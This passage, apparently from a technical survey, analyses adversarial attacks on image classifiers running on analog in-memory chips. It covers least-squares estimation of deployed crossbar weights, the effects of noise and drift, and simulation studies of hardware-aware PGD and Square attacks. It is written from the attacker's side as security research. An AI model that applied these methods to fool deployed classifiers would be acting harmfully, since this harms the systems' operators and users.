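The attacker also doesn't need the conductance of every device, because the output and the gradient depend only on the difference between a weight's positive and negative components. A pair at 0 and 30 microsiemens acts the same as a pair at 5 and 35, and the attacker can't tell them apart with any number of ordinary reads. So a full tile of the HERMES chip has only 65,536 unknowns, although it contains 262,144 devices. The separate conductances would matter for predicting read noise or drift, which depend on the state of each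 device, but an attacker with access to the chip can measure again instead.

### How many reads an accurate estimate takes

Suppose that the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and that each weight fluctuates independently from read to read with spread r. The 256 fluctuations add up to an output error with a variance of about 256r². Least squares passes this variance on to each estimated weight, multiplied by a diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, whose average for such inputs is 1/(B − 257). The typical error of one surrogate weight is therefore about

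$$r\sqrt{\frac{256}{B-257}}.$$

The error is 0.38 times the noise of a single read with 2,000 reads and 0.11 times with 20,000. Lammie and colleagues used 2,000 reads per crossbar in their attack on a physical chip. At 300 reads, just above the minimum of 256, the solution is unique but almost useless. Its error is 2.4 times the noise of a single read, because some combinations of weights barely affect any of the recorded outputs.

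Whether the least-squares estimate is good enough depends on the programming noise, since an attacker without an estimate would use the target weights. If programming noise and read noise are equally large, least squares is more accurate than the target weights only after 513 reads. If the read noise is twice as large as the programming noise, this threshold rises to 1,281 reads.

The benefit can be large in a deep network. In the earlier ten-layer calculation, an attacker who records the layer inputs but uses the target weights keeps 33 per cent of the attack's effect when the programming errors are half as large as the weights. With equally large read noise and 2,000 reads per tile, using the surrogate weights instead raises that share to about 87 per cent. When the programming errors are a tenth as large as the weights, the same measurement raises it from 95 to 99 per cent, which is hardly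 worth the effort.

The calculation assumes the attacker sees the output of each tile. A layer with 1,152 inputs, such as one that applies 3 × 3 filters to 128 channels, occupies five tiles, and the chip adds their partial results. An attacker who sees only the total has to estimate all 1,152 weights of an output together, which raises the error after 2,000 reads from 0.38 to 1.17 times the noise of a single read.

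Testing one line at a time reduces the error from read noise at least as fast as using random inputs on all lines. An attacker who splits 2,000 reads evenly among 256 lines gets about eight reads per weight and an error of 0.36r, slightly less than with random inputs. Using all lines together helps with output noise, which has the same size however many lines are active. If each line carries the full positive or negative input on every read, every read helps estimate all 256 weights of an output, and the error from output noise is a sixteenth of the error from testing one line at a time.

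Chip designers can use the same effect when they write the weights. *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (2023) presents a method that applies random inputs and adjusts the conductances by gradient descent to reduce the error of the whole multiplication. Designers then do not need high-resolution converters to read the small conductance of a single cell. An attacker instead leaves the conductances fixed and adjusts the estimate by gradient descent.

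### Noise that lasts and conductances that drift

The square-root formula requires fresh noise at every read. Slow 1/f noise violates this condition, as it does when an attacker averages gradients. Suppose that a component with half of the noise variance stays constant throughout the session and has an independent value when the attacker later uses the estimate. Measured against the long-term average of the weights, the error after 2,000 reads is then 0.76r instead of 0.38r, and 20,000 reads reduce it only to 0.71r. Spreading the same reads over a longer period would help more than adding reads in quick succession.

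For an immediate attack, the estimate should again include the slow noise. Lammie and colleagues accordingly tie each estimate to a particular period of elapsed time. They suggest inferring Ĝ again when the conductances have changed, since reprogramming all the devices after every adversarial example would be undesirable.

The effect of drift on the measurement depends mainly on how long ago the weights were programmed. Because drift is logarithmic in time, a conductance changes by about the same amount between one minute and ten minutes after programming as between ten minutes and a hundred. A ten-minute measurement that starts one minute after programming covers slightly more than one tenfold step. A one-minute measurement that starts an hour after programming covers less than a hundredth of a step, so its first and last reads measure practically the same matrix.

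An estimate also goes out of date faster on a newly programmed chip. The time since programming grows by 1.4 factors of ten between the first hour and the end of the first day, but by only 0.3 during the second day, so the conductances drift less. If most weights shrink by a similar factor, the attacker can correct an old estimate by fitting one factor per output, which takes far fewer reads than a full estimate. But devices drift at different rates, so the attacker eventually has to measure the individual weights again.

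### Errors in the recorded inputs

Least squares treats X as exact. If the attacker measures the inputs with a noisy probe, the estimate is biased, and more reads do not help. For independent inputs, the estimated weights shrink by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1+q^2},$$

where q is the spread of the probe's error divided by the spread of the inputs. An error of 10 per cent shrinks the weights by 1 per cent, and an error of 30 per cent shrinks them by 8. If every weight in a layer shrinks equally, the signs of the gradient stay the same and projected gradient descent loses almost nothing.

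Correlated inputs are worse because the estimates shrink unevenly. Take two neighbouring inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and weights of 0.5 and −0.1. The inputs usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies little, and a probe error of 30 per cent is almost as large as that variation. Regression then recovers 95 per cent of the sum of the two weights but only 53 per cent of their difference. The estimates are 0.35 and 0.03, so the second has the wrong sign. An attacker who knows the size of the probe's error can correct for it by subtracting its expected contribution from XXᵀ, or can reduce it by measuring the same input repeatedly.

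Errors that the chip makes after the recording point do much less damage. If the attacker records the digital number that enters a digital-to-analog converter, and the converter then adds random noise to the pulse, this noise reaches the output and averages out like any other. A constant error is even less of a problem. If a converter makes all pulses on one line 2 per cent too long, regression finds weights that are 2 per cent too large on that line. These are the right weights for the attack, because the backward pass needs the derivative with respect to the recorded number. A constant offset at the output adds one unknown per output, which the attacker can fit by adding an input that always equals 1.

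So the attacker should record digital codes wherever possible. An outsider who has to probe the circuits or use a side channel is likely to introduce the kind of error that biases the estimate.

### Natural activations as test inputs

An attacker who cannot drive the crossbars directly has to use the inputs they receive when the network classifies images. Lammie and colleagues point out that the same optimisation problem applies to measurements made with these inputs. The attacker usually needs more reads, because natural inputs are correlated and often zero.

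Correlation ρ between two inputs multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). Compared with independent inputs, the error is 2.3 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and 7 times as large at 0.99. With many correlated inputs, the errors are largest in the directions along which the inputs vary least. Sparse inputs also increase the error. If a rectifier is on in 1 per cent of reads, a session of 2,000 reads has only 20 that carry information about the weights that multiply its output, and the error due to output noise is ten times as large as for an input of the same size that is always on.

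Convolutional layers partly make up for this because one image supplies many input vectors. At 1,024 reads per 32 × 32 image, 20 images provide over 20,000 reads. Once the network has reduced the image to 8 × 8 positions, 20,000 reads require 313 images. A fully connected layer at the end receives one vector per image, so it needs 20,000 images. These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of convolutional layers, because neighbouring 3 × 3 patches share six of their nine positions and reads in quick succession share slow noise.

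The attack itself produces further reads, because the attacker runs a forward pass before every step and can record the inputs and outputs. These inputs all lie close to one image and repeat the same few directions, so the reads are a poor basis for a complete estimate. They are more useful for updating an existing estimate.

### Starting from the target weights

An attacker who knows the target weights can use them to compensate for missing or noisy data. The usual technique is regularisation, which adds a penalty for moving away from a prior guess:

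$$\min_{\hat{G}}\ \|\hat{G}X - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|\hat{G} - W\|^2.$$

Both norms here run over all entries of the matrix. The solution is

$$\hat{G} = W + (Y - WX)X^T(XX^T + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

where I is the identity matrix. The attacker computes the outputs that the target weights would give, subtracts them from the measured outputs and uses the difference to correct W. In directions that the inputs never cover, the correction is zero and the target weights remain. The solution is unique for any number of reads as long as λ is positive.

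The best value of λ is the variance of the output error divided by the variance of the programming error. Increasing λ keeps the estimate closer to the target weights, which helps when reads are noisy, but a smaller value is better if the chip's weights are far from their targets. An attacker who doesn't know these variances can try several values of λ and choose the one whose estimated weights best predict the outputs of reads left out of the fit.

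| Reads per tile | Least squares | Regularised towards target weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | no unique solution | 88% |
| 300 | 244% | 76% |
| 512 | 100% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 35% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 11% |

*Typical error of a surrogate weight as a share of the programming error, for a tile with 256 inputs, equally large read noise and the best λ (original calculation).*

Regularisation therefore helps most when the attacker has few reads. With 300 reads, the estimate is much worse than the target weights without regularisation and clearly better than them with it. With 2,000 random inputs the gain is small, but it would be larger for natural activations, because some directions remain poorly measured even after thousands of reads.

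The prior has to be on the same scale as the deployed weights. After mapping the weights to conductances, the software of Lammie and colleagues adjusts the maximum conductance of each column, and drift then reduces the conductances further. If the attacker pulls the estimate towards unscaled weights from a public repository, the penalty adds error. The attacker can largely avoid this by first fitting a scale factor for each output. For later measurements, the previous estimate is usually a better prior than the target weights, since it already contains the programming errors.

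Gradient descent is another way to solve the same problem. After each read, the attacker changes the estimate slightly in the direction that reduces the error of the predicted output:

$$\hat{G} \leftarrow \hat{G} - \eta(\hat{G}x - \tilde{y})x^T.$$

With a suitably decreasing step size η, this converges to the least-squares solution. It saves little time or memory on a single tile, because a computer inverts a 256 × 256 matrix almost instantly and can add up XXᵀ and YXᵀ without storing the reads. But it also works for the unsquared norm and for models with saturating converters. With a constant step size, old reads gradually lose influence, so the estimate tracks drift. If the attacker starts from the target weights and stops early, the estimate stays close to its starting values in poorly measured directions, much as it does under regularisation.

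### Limits of a single matrix

According to Rasch and colleagues, the errors of analog multiplication are often non-deterministic or nonlinear. An attacker can reduce the effect of non-deterministic errors by collecting more reads, but no number of reads will yield a single matrix that reproduces a nonlinear error.

Saturation is the simplest case. When a current exceeds the range of the analog-to-digital converter, the converter returns its largest number, even if the input increases further. Including such reads in the regression makes the estimated weights too small. It is better to leave these reads out and to set the derivative to zero wherever an output saturates during the attack.

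Voltage drop along the wires is harder to deal with because it changes the apparent weights. A large total current lowers the voltage across the devices, so each contributes less than it would alone. A device's apparent weight is therefore smaller when many lines are active than when few are.

*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters on a small chip. The chip has a 16 × 16 array of floating-gate cells, which are transistors that store a weight as trapped charge. It encodes each input as the length of a pulse. Besides voltage drop, the chip has crosstalk, in which an active line weakens the currents of the cells on the line next to it. The researchers used regression to estimate the weights separately from four sets of inputs: one line active at a time, all lines active except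 one, 512 random vectors, and 512 images of handwritten digits reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. They then used each estimate to predict the chip's outputs for 512 new digit images.

The four sets gave different weights for the same cells, and Filippeschi and colleagues conclude that the "true" weight depends on the context. Random vectors and digit images gave the best predictions, with errors of 3.9 and 3.1 per cent of the typical output. Digit images did better even though natural inputs are usually correlated, so matching the conditions of use mattered more here than covering all directions evenly. But even coverage was easy with only 16 inputs and 512 reads, and it could matter more on a tile with 256 inputs.

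Random inputs are at a disadvantage because the attacker needs the derivative of the crossbar's output near one particular image. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the least-squares matrix equals the derivative averaged over all those inputs, by Stein's lemma. The two agree if the crossbar is nearly linear. Otherwise, an attacker who can drive the crossbar directly could add small random changes to natural activations, which keeps the operating conditions realistic and still covers every input direction.

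Modelling the physical effects improves the estimate further. When Filippeschi and colleagues included crosstalk and voltage drop in the regression, the error fell to 2.3 per cent with random vectors and 1.5 per cent with digit images. Most of the improvement came from including crosstalk, though they caution that this depends on the test images and the array size. Their model used a single typical value for the strength of the column amplifiers, but the measured columns differed, so calibrating each column separately might reduce the error further. Learned crossbar emulators are meant to capture the physical effects without modelling them explicitly, but Lammie and colleagues left them out of their attack because the emulators need a large amount of data from the specific chip.

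The plain matrix may be enough for the backward pass. Filippeschi and colleagues also retrained three simulated networks, using the detailed model in the forward pass and an ideal multiplication in the backward pass. Before retraining, the nonlinear effects had raised the error rate of the largest network, which classified CIFAR-10 images, by 22 percentage points. After one pass through the training data, its accuracy was slightly above that of a version with only input and output rounding. This agrees with Wright and colleagues' findings in physical networks. The same caution applies here, because an attack's perturbation limit is fixed.

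## Chip measurements: how far programmed weights stray from their targets

Chip engineers use the same regression to check how accurately they have programmed a crossbar, by comparing the estimated weights with the known targets. An attacker can also use this comparison to learn how much of the chip's error disappears once they have measured the weights.

### Weight error and residual error

Le Gallo and colleagues made this comparison on all 64 cores of the HERMES chip. They programmed a random matrix W into each core, applied 2,048 random input vectors and fitted a matrix Ŵ to the measured outputs. For an input x with measured output y, the error then splits into two parts:

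$$y - Wx = (\hat{W}x - Wx) + (y - \hat{W}x).$$

The first part of the output error is the weight error, which even a perfect multiplier would make if it held the wrong weights. The second part is the residual, which includes read noise, leakage currents, uneven converters and voltage loss along the wires. An attacker who predicts the chip's outputs from the target weights makes both errors, while an attacker with good surrogate weights makes only the residual error.

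The split is slightly imprecise because regression counts some random noise as weight error. With 2,048 reads and 256 unknown weights per output, it counts about one eighth of the noise variance this way (an original calculation, like the others in this section without a named source). Even a chip with perfect weights would therefore appear to have a small weight error.

The relative size of the two parts depended on how many devices held each weight. Le Gallo and colleagues first used one device per weight, with a maximum conductance of 80 converter units. They stopped programming a device when its reading was within 5 units of the target (6 per cent of the maximum), or after 30 attempts. Almost all of the resulting output error was weight error, so an attacker who measured the weights could have removed most of it.

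With two devices per weight, the maximum rose to 160 units, so the same margin was only 3 per cent of it. The weight error fell considerably, but the residual became noticeable. Le Gallo and colleagues attribute the larger residual to additional leakage and to the higher currents, which reach the less linear part of the converter's range.

They also used the two states in which a phase-change device fluctuates least, fully crystalline and fully amorphous. If a weight needs more conductance than one device can supply, the chip makes one device fully crystalline and tunes the other. For a smaller weight, it tunes one device and makes the other fully amorphous. The IBM group later reported that this state-dependent mapping raised accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.71 percentage points in a two-core experiment.

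The overall precision was still low by digital standards. Le Gallo and colleagues compared the chip with a digital processor that has 8-bit inputs and outputs. The chip was about as accurate as that processor with 3-bit weights when it used one device per weight, and between the 3-bit and 4-bit versions when it used two.

A ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, lost little accuracy on the chip after being trained to tolerate noise. It classified 93.67 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly in software, 92.81 per cent on the chip with two devices per weight and 92.23 per cent with one. Simulations that included only the measured weight errors and 8-bit rounding came close to the chip results, and the weight errors caused most of the loss. For this network, then, a plain matrix with the deployed weights accounts for most of the difference between the chip and the software. That is encouraging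 for an attacker, although similar accuracy does not guarantee similar gradients.

### Programming by gradient descent

Operators can also reduce the weight error with the gradient-descent programming described earlier. *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores*, presented at the 2022 International Electron Devices Meeting, compares this method with device-by-device programming on two phase-change cores, each with 256 × 256 cells and made in a 14-nanometre process. The paper uses the least-squares estimate to separate weight error from "nonlinear error".

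For a batch of B random inputs with measured outputs ỹ, the gradient of half the mean squared error for the weight between input j and output i is

$$g_{ij} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\tilde{y}_{i,b} - (Wx_b)_i\big)\,x_{j,b}.$$

If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, this average approaches the error of that one weight as B grows. In a small batch, the errors of the other 255 weights on the same output interfere. This interference is about twice a typical weight error with 64 inputs and about equal to it with 256. Averaging over more batches reduces it further.

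The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Gradient-descent programming outperformed device-by-device programming at batch sizes of 64 and above, with the best results at 256 and above. An attacker's regression solves for all the weights together, so with enough reads it avoids this interference, but noise still affects its estimates.

With two devices per polarity, gradient-descent programming reduced the weight error so far that mainly nonlinear error limited the accuracy of the multiplication. In the network test, ResNet-9 accuracy rose from 84.75 to 86.01 per cent. The IBM group later found that the best settings did not depend on the weights being programmed, so an operator can use them on many cores without retuning. Lammie and colleagues used the method to program the chip they attacked.

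Drift then increases the weight error. The two-core study included a 24-hour drift test, and Le Gallo and colleagues also tracked drift on HERMES. The weight error on HERMES grew even after they rescaled each core's output to correct for the average loss of conductance, because devices drift at slightly different rates. The residual fell slightly because smaller currents used less of the converter's range.

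### Device readouts and the working matrix

An attacker might also try to read each device separately, for instance through a chip's test interface, and use the readings as surrogate weights. Device-by-device programming uses such readings to check whether each device has reached its target. But *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* reports that the readings disagree with the regression estimates. After gradient-descent programming, the readings could be further from the target weights than after device-by-device programming, even though the multiplication was more accurate.

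Voltage loss can make a correctly tuned device appear to miss its target. Suppose a device has a target of 40 microsiemens but contributes 5 per cent less when many lines are active. Gradient descent raises its conductance to about 42.1 microsiemens, which gives the right output in normal use. A separate reading, taken with the other lines off, gives 42.1, an apparent error of 5 per cent, while regression on normal inputs gives 40.

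The regression estimate therefore describes the computation better, and the attacker should prefer it for the backward pass. In this example, even the target weight is a better surrogate than the device reading. An attacker with a full set of readouts should test them against the outputs for a few ordinary inputs before relying on them.

### The noise model fitted to HERMES

Lammie and colleagues built their simulation of the HERMES chip from measurements of each kind of noise. Apart from 8-bit rounding at the converters, one multiplication in their model has the form

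$$\tilde{y} = (W + E + N)x + \xi.$$

All three random terms are Gaussian with mean zero. E is the programming noise, and its spread is a cubic function of the weight's size w, measured as a fraction of the largest weight:

$$\sigma_E(w) = a_0 + a_1 w + a_2 w^2 + a_3 w^3.$$

The four coefficients come from a fit to the chip. The read noise N follows a lookup table, and the output noise ξ has a constant spread. In drift simulations, each device also gets a random drift rate whose mean and spread depend on its conductance, and its read noise shrinks in proportion to its conductance.

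The simulated network classified 84.85 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the chip's 84.31 per cent. The agreement supports the model's statistics, although the model simplifies the timing of the noise. The simulation draws E once and draws new fluctuations for each batch of images, whereas a real device fluctuates between the many reads needed for a single image.

The cubic helps even an attacker who measures the chip, because it improves the regularised estimate. The attacker can calculate a separate λ for each weight from that weight's σ_E², which keeps the estimate closer to the target where programming is usually accurate.

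Copying the published scale would be risky, however, because published figures differ. Lammie and colleagues equate one converter unit with about 0.115 microsiemens and give a typical maximum conductance of 160 microsiemens, or about 1,390 units. Le Gallo and colleagues set the maximum at 160 units, or about 18 microsiemens by the same conversion. The two papers may count units at different converter settings, or one figure may have the wrong unit. An attacker should calibrate the scale on the target chip instead.

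### Ten bits per weight

More recent chips can store weights much more precisely. Zurla, Vignali and colleagues (2025), in *High-Precision Close-to-Analog Programming of PCM Cells as Devices for AiMC Edge-AI*, report 10.55 effective bits on a 28-nanometre phase-change prototype. Antolini, Lico and colleagues (2026) explain the method in a longer journal article with the same title and report 10.5 bits for the weights of a small digit-recognition network.

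The method removes a limit on the reading that follows each programming pulse. The chip's converters have to handle the summed current of a whole column, so the largest reading from one cell covers only about 1/128 of their range. This leaves 3 bits of resolution. The chip therefore reads the cell M times and adds up the results, which raises the resolution to

$$3 + \log_2 M$$

bits, or 14.2 bits for M = 2,400. Repetition helps only because the cell's noise makes the readings vary. If every reading gave the same number, the sum would contain no new information. Antolini and colleagues read 1,600 cells 1,200 times each and found enough variation in all of them. They put the additional programming time for 2,400 readings at only 6.1 per cent, since most of the time goes into setting up the programming circuit.

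The effective number of bits in these results is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{\text{largest programmable value}}{\text{spread of the programming error}}\right).$$

At 10.5 bits, the typical error is 0.07 per cent of the largest value. This programming measure uses the sum of many readings of one weight, so it leaves out most of the read noise that affects a single multiplication. It also leaves out the effects that appear when all lines are active, so it is not comparable with the 3 to 4 bits that Le Gallo and colleagues measured for whole multiplications. Antolini and colleagues list earlier methods at 4 to 6 bits by the programming measure. They also claim 14.2 bits for random weights, but this equals the theoretical resolution for M = 2,400, which they describe as an upper bound. The 10.5 bits measured with network weights are therefore the safer figure.

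Antolini and colleagues programmed a 380 × 380 matrix with different values of M and tested it with 10,000 inputs. After 24 hours without drift compensation, multiplication accuracy had dropped sharply, and a larger M no longer made a significant difference. When they used reference cells to correct for the average drift, the accuracy gain from using M = 2,400 instead of a single reading was 4.8 per cent after 24 hours and 9.7 per cent after two periods of heating that sped up the drift.

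For whole multiplications, the recent gains are smaller. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, measured more than 5 bits of precision on a new phase-change device and put comparable technology at 3 to 4 bits. During a read, the current bypasses the noisy amorphous region through a thin conducting layer beside the phase-change material. Relative read noise was a quarter of that in a conventional device of the same material, and drift in the amorphous state was up to 20 times slower. However, the test array had only 10 × 8 devices, and a 256 × 256 tile has longer wires and larger currents.

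### Less uncertainty for the attacker

Programming the weights more accurately mainly helps an attacker who has the trained model but cannot measure the chip. The earlier ten-layer calculation gives a rough estimate of how much it helps, if the spread of the weights is one third of the largest weight.

| Programming precision | Everything computed from target weights | Layer inputs recorded on the chip |
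|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 24% | 84% |
| 6 bits | 71% | 99% |
| 10.5 bits | 99% | over 99% |

*Share of a sign attack's full effect that remains immediately after programming, without read noise (original calculation).*

Access to the chip helps the attacker a great deal at 4 bits, but much less at 10.5 bits, where the target weights in a leaked copy of the model are nearly enough to compute the right gradient. Measured weights can even be less accurate than the targets. If the programming error is a tenth of the read noise, plain least squares needs about 26,000 reads per tile before it is more accurate than the target weights.

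Drift gradually makes the attacker less certain of the weights again, mainly because of differences between devices. Antolini and colleagues found that these differences stayed smaller over time when they programmed the weights with more readings, so the attacker keeps part of the advantage.

Reducing read noise requires better devices, not better programming. By the earlier regression formula, if read noise were four times lower, an attacker would need only about 370 reads to reach the accuracy that now takes 2,000. Slower drift would also keep the estimate valid for longer. Lammie and colleagues likewise expect the chips' inherent resistance to adversarial inputs to decrease as devices and circuits improve.

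## Simulation studies: attackers who know the crossbar and attackers who do not

Few researchers have an analog chip to attack, so most of the evidence about white-box attacks comes from simulated crossbars. In a simulation, researchers can run the same attack with and without knowledge of the hardware and measure how much that knowledge helps. Roy and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 (formally published in 2021), and later simulations built on their method.

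### A neural network that imitates a crossbar

A circuit simulator can calculate the currents in a crossbar accurately, but it is too slow to run a whole neural network on thousands of images. Roy and colleagues therefore used a faster emulator, *GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020), a small neural network trained to reproduce the results of circuit simulations for many combinations of input voltages and conductances.

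The simulated devices are resistive memory (RRAM), in which a conducting filament extends towards an electrode and the remaining gap sets the conductance. Their current is proportional to sinh(V/V₀), where V is the voltage across the device and V₀ is 0.25 volts, so they don't follow Ohm's law exactly. A device carries 18 per cent more current at 0.25 volts than its conductance at very low voltage would suggest, and 81 per cent more at 0.5 volts. (Calculations in this section without a named source are again original.) This nonlinearity and the voltage lost along the wires together make the error depend on the inputs, so no single matrix reproduces it exactly.

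A small network of weighted sums is poor at multiplying its inputs by one another, so Chakraborty and colleagues did not train theirs to predict the output current directly. It predicts only the ratio f_R of the ideal current to the real one, and the simulator then divides the exact product by this ratio:

$$I = \frac{I_{ideal}}{f_R(V, G)}.$$

For a 64 × 64 crossbar, the emulator takes 64 voltages and 4,096 conductances as inputs, 4,160 in total. Its predictions were 7 times as accurate as those of a model that included only the resistances at 0.25 volts, and almost 13 times as accurate at 0.5 volts.

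The ratio depends only on the voltages and conductances, so the emulator always returns the same output for the same input. Its error is fixed, with no fluctuation N(t). Attacks on the emulator can therefore show what happens when the attacker's model of the hardware is wrong, but not what happens when the chip's output changes from one read to the next.

### Attackers who ignore the crossbar

Roy and colleagues emulated three crossbars and measured the quality of each by its non-ideality factor, the average of

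$$\frac{I_{ideal} - I}{I_{ideal}}.$$

The factor was 0.07 for a 64 × 64 crossbar whose devices have a minimum resistance of 300 kilohms, 0.14 for a 32 × 32 crossbar with a minimum of 100 kilohms, and 0.26 for a 64 × 64 crossbar with a minimum of 100 kilohms. On the last crossbar, an output that should be 10 microamperes is on average 7.4. Large crossbars lose more current because their wires are longer, and low device resistance makes the wires' resistance matter more.

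The factor is an imperfect guide to how much weaker an attack should become. If every output in a layer shrank by 26 per cent, the operator could correct this by rescaling them all equally, and the signs of the gradient would stay the same. Only uneven shrinkage changes the gradient's direction, and an average doesn't show how uneven the shrinkage is.

Roy and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes). The unaware attacker knew the trained weights and ran 30 steps of PGD in software, as if the network ran on exact digital hardware. The aware attacker always used an emulator of the crossbar with factor 0.26, even when the target used a different crossbar.

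| Target hardware | No attack | Unaware attacker | Attacker with a model of the 0.26 crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 92.44% | 19.64% | not applicable |
| Crossbar, factor 0.07 | 90.35% | 17.56% | 43.45% |
| Crossbar, factor 0.14 | 90.42% | 46.12% | 31.78% |
| Crossbar, factor 0.26 | 88.34% | 54.98% | 28.84% |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Roy and colleagues' simulations, with a perturbation limit of 1/255.*

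Against the unaware attacker, the crossbar with factor 0.26 kept 35.34 percentage points more accuracy than digital hardware. The gain was 22.69 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.90 on ImageNet, where the network still classified only about 10 per cent of images correctly. The crossbar with factor 0.07 gave no protection on CIFAR-10.

These gains apply to a very small perturbation. A limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by one level out of 256. With this limit, the unaware attack succeeded on about 38 per cent of the images that the worst of the three crossbars had classified correctly, compared with 79 per cent on digital hardware. With a limit of 2/255, it succeeded on 81 per cent. So on the worst crossbar, the unaware attacker needed about one extra level per colour value to match the success rate on digital hardware.

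Roy and colleagues also tested a simple software defence that rounded the colour values of the input images to 4 bits. On digital hardware, accuracy under the same attack was 55.29 per cent, almost exactly the same as with the worst crossbar, and the rounding reduced accuracy on unaltered images less than that crossbar did.

### The crossbar in the loop

The aware attacker ran forward passes on the emulated crossbar and computed derivatives as if each multiplication were exact, as Wright and colleagues did in physical training. The backward pass used the target weights, not surrogate weights fitted by regression.

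When the attacker's emulator matched the target, accuracy on the worst crossbar fell from 54.98 to 28.84 per cent. The attack succeeded on about 67 per cent of the correctly classified images, still fewer than the 79 per cent on digital hardware. The emulator has no random noise, so noisy gradients cannot explain the difference. The wrong derivatives probably explain part of it, although the network on the crossbar may also be slightly harder to fool. An attacker in this simulation could have tested whether the derivatives were responsible by fitting a matrix to each tile, or by differentiating through the emulator, which is itself a neural network. With a limit of 2/255, the matched attack reduced accuracy to 1.87 per cent, so the difference hardly mattered.

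The attack with a mismatched emulator was clearly stronger than the unaware attack on the crossbar with factor 0.14, but much weaker on the one with factor 0.07, where it left 43.45 per cent accuracy instead of 17.56. (Roy and colleagues compare 43.45 with 0.60 per cent, but 0.60 is the ImageNet result.) They conclude that an incorrect crossbar model was worse than no model in this case. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where using the mismatched emulator lowered accuracy from 24.22 to 10.86 per cent on the 0.14 crossbar and raised it from 6.53 to 28.21 per cent on the 0.07 crossbar.

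The non-ideality factors may explain this. A digital model, which has a factor of zero, is closer to the crossbar with factor 0.07 than the model with factor 0.26 is. For the crossbar with factor 0.14, the 0.26 model is slightly closer. An attacker should therefore use a hardware model only if it is closer to the target than exact arithmetic is, although two targets are not much evidence for a general rule. An attacker who can try a few inputs on the target can instead run both attacks and keep the one that works better.

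The emulator gives every crossbar of one type the same errors, so a matching emulator is an exact copy of the target, including each device's errors. The matched result therefore describes an attacker who holds the target chip, and the mismatched results describe one who has the wrong type of chip. None of these tests involves two chips of the same design. An attacker with an accurate simulation of the right design, but without the target's own errors, would probably get results between these two.

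Access to the hardware's outputs also helped attackers who did not know the weights. In one experiment, the attacker queried the network, trained three substitute networks on its outputs and attacked them together. With perturbations limited to 4/255, substitutes trained on the digital network's outputs reduced the worst crossbar's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 30.35 per cent. Substitutes trained on that crossbar's own outputs reduced it to 1.27 per cent. A better match to the hardware cannot fully explain this result, because the digital network kept 18.91 per cent accuracy when the substitutes were trained on its own outputs.

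### Analog errors that move the boundary

Roy and colleagues also tested the same crossbars with the Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They generated the adversarial images with 1,000 queries to the digital network and a perturbation limit of 4/255, then classified them on the crossbars. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.29 per cent on digital hardware and 36.47, 73.79 and 71.18 per cent on the three crossbars, in order of increasing non-ideality. Inaccurate gradients cannot weaken an attack that uses none, so they conclude that the analog errors also change the inference itself.

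Even the best crossbar gained 27 points against the Square Attack, although it gave no protection against PGD. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. The Square Attack stops at the digital network's first mistake, so many of its images end up just across a class boundary, and a small shift of that boundary returns them to the correct side. PGD kept increasing the loss for all 30 steps, which moved its images further from the boundary. Much of the gain against the Square Attack may therefore disappear if the attacker continues past the first mistake.

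Most of the crossbar's advantage disappeared when the attacker queried the emulated crossbar instead of the digital network. Roy and colleagues allowed only 30 queries because emulation was very slow, and they raised the perturbation limit to 8/255. Under these conditions, the digital network kept 67.5 per cent accuracy and a crossbar that matched the attacker's kept 66.6 per cent. On a real chip, read noise would also make some useless changes look helpful to the attacker.

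### Software-generated and hardware-generated attacks

Bhattacharjee and Panda also published their simulations in 2020. They compared adversarial images computed from the software network with images computed from the network on the crossbar. In most of their tests, the hardware-generated images worked slightly worse on the crossbar, although the reasoning so far suggests they should work better.

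Their crossbar model is simpler than GENIEx. It combines the wire resistances and a random 10 per cent spread in each device's conductance into a fixed matrix of altered conductances, whose errors do not depend on the input. They put this matrix into an ordinary software network without retraining the network. The hardware-generated attack should therefore have had exact gradients, like an attack with perfect surrogate weights and no read noise.

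Bhattacharjee and Panda measured robustness by adversarial loss, which is accuracy without an attack minus accuracy under attack. For a network with eight weight layers on CIFAR-10 and PGD with a limit of 8/255, the loss was 83.97 points in software. On 16 × 16 crossbars, it was 75.29 points with software-generated images and 71.97 with hardware-generated ones. On 64 × 64 crossbars, the losses were 70.58 and 67.38. They attribute the smaller losses to the crossbar's errors, which obfuscate the gradients.

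This measure favours hardware that is inaccurate before the attack. A network that classifies 75 per cent of images correctly can lose at most 75 percentage points. The crossbars reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and larger crossbars reduced it more. This alone would make them look more robust than software. The adversarial success rate avoids this problem.

The lower ceiling does not explain why hardware-generated images did worse than software-generated ones, since both started from the same accuracy on the same crossbar. An attacker who knows the deployed weights exactly should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the result more likely reflects a weak hardware-generated attack than a robust crossbar. Roy and colleagues' matched attack was much stronger than their unaware one, even though its derivatives were less accurate. An attacker with the hardware can also generate both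 kinds of image and use the better one.

On CIFAR-100, the adversarial loss under PGD stopped growing as the perturbation limit increased, which Bhattacharjee and Panda present as better resilience. Athalye and colleagues list the same behaviour among their signs of obfuscated gradients. The loss may also have levelled off because the attack had already removed nearly all the accuracy.

*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021) presents the comparison again with the same crossbar settings and identical figures for the hardware-generated PGD attack on CIFAR-10, so it is not an independent confirmation. Paudel, Pentsos and Tragoudas, in *On the Resiliency of an Analog Memristive Architecture against Adversarial Attacks*, also found an analog design more resilient than software. Their design uses analog components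 for the activation functions as well as the multiplications.

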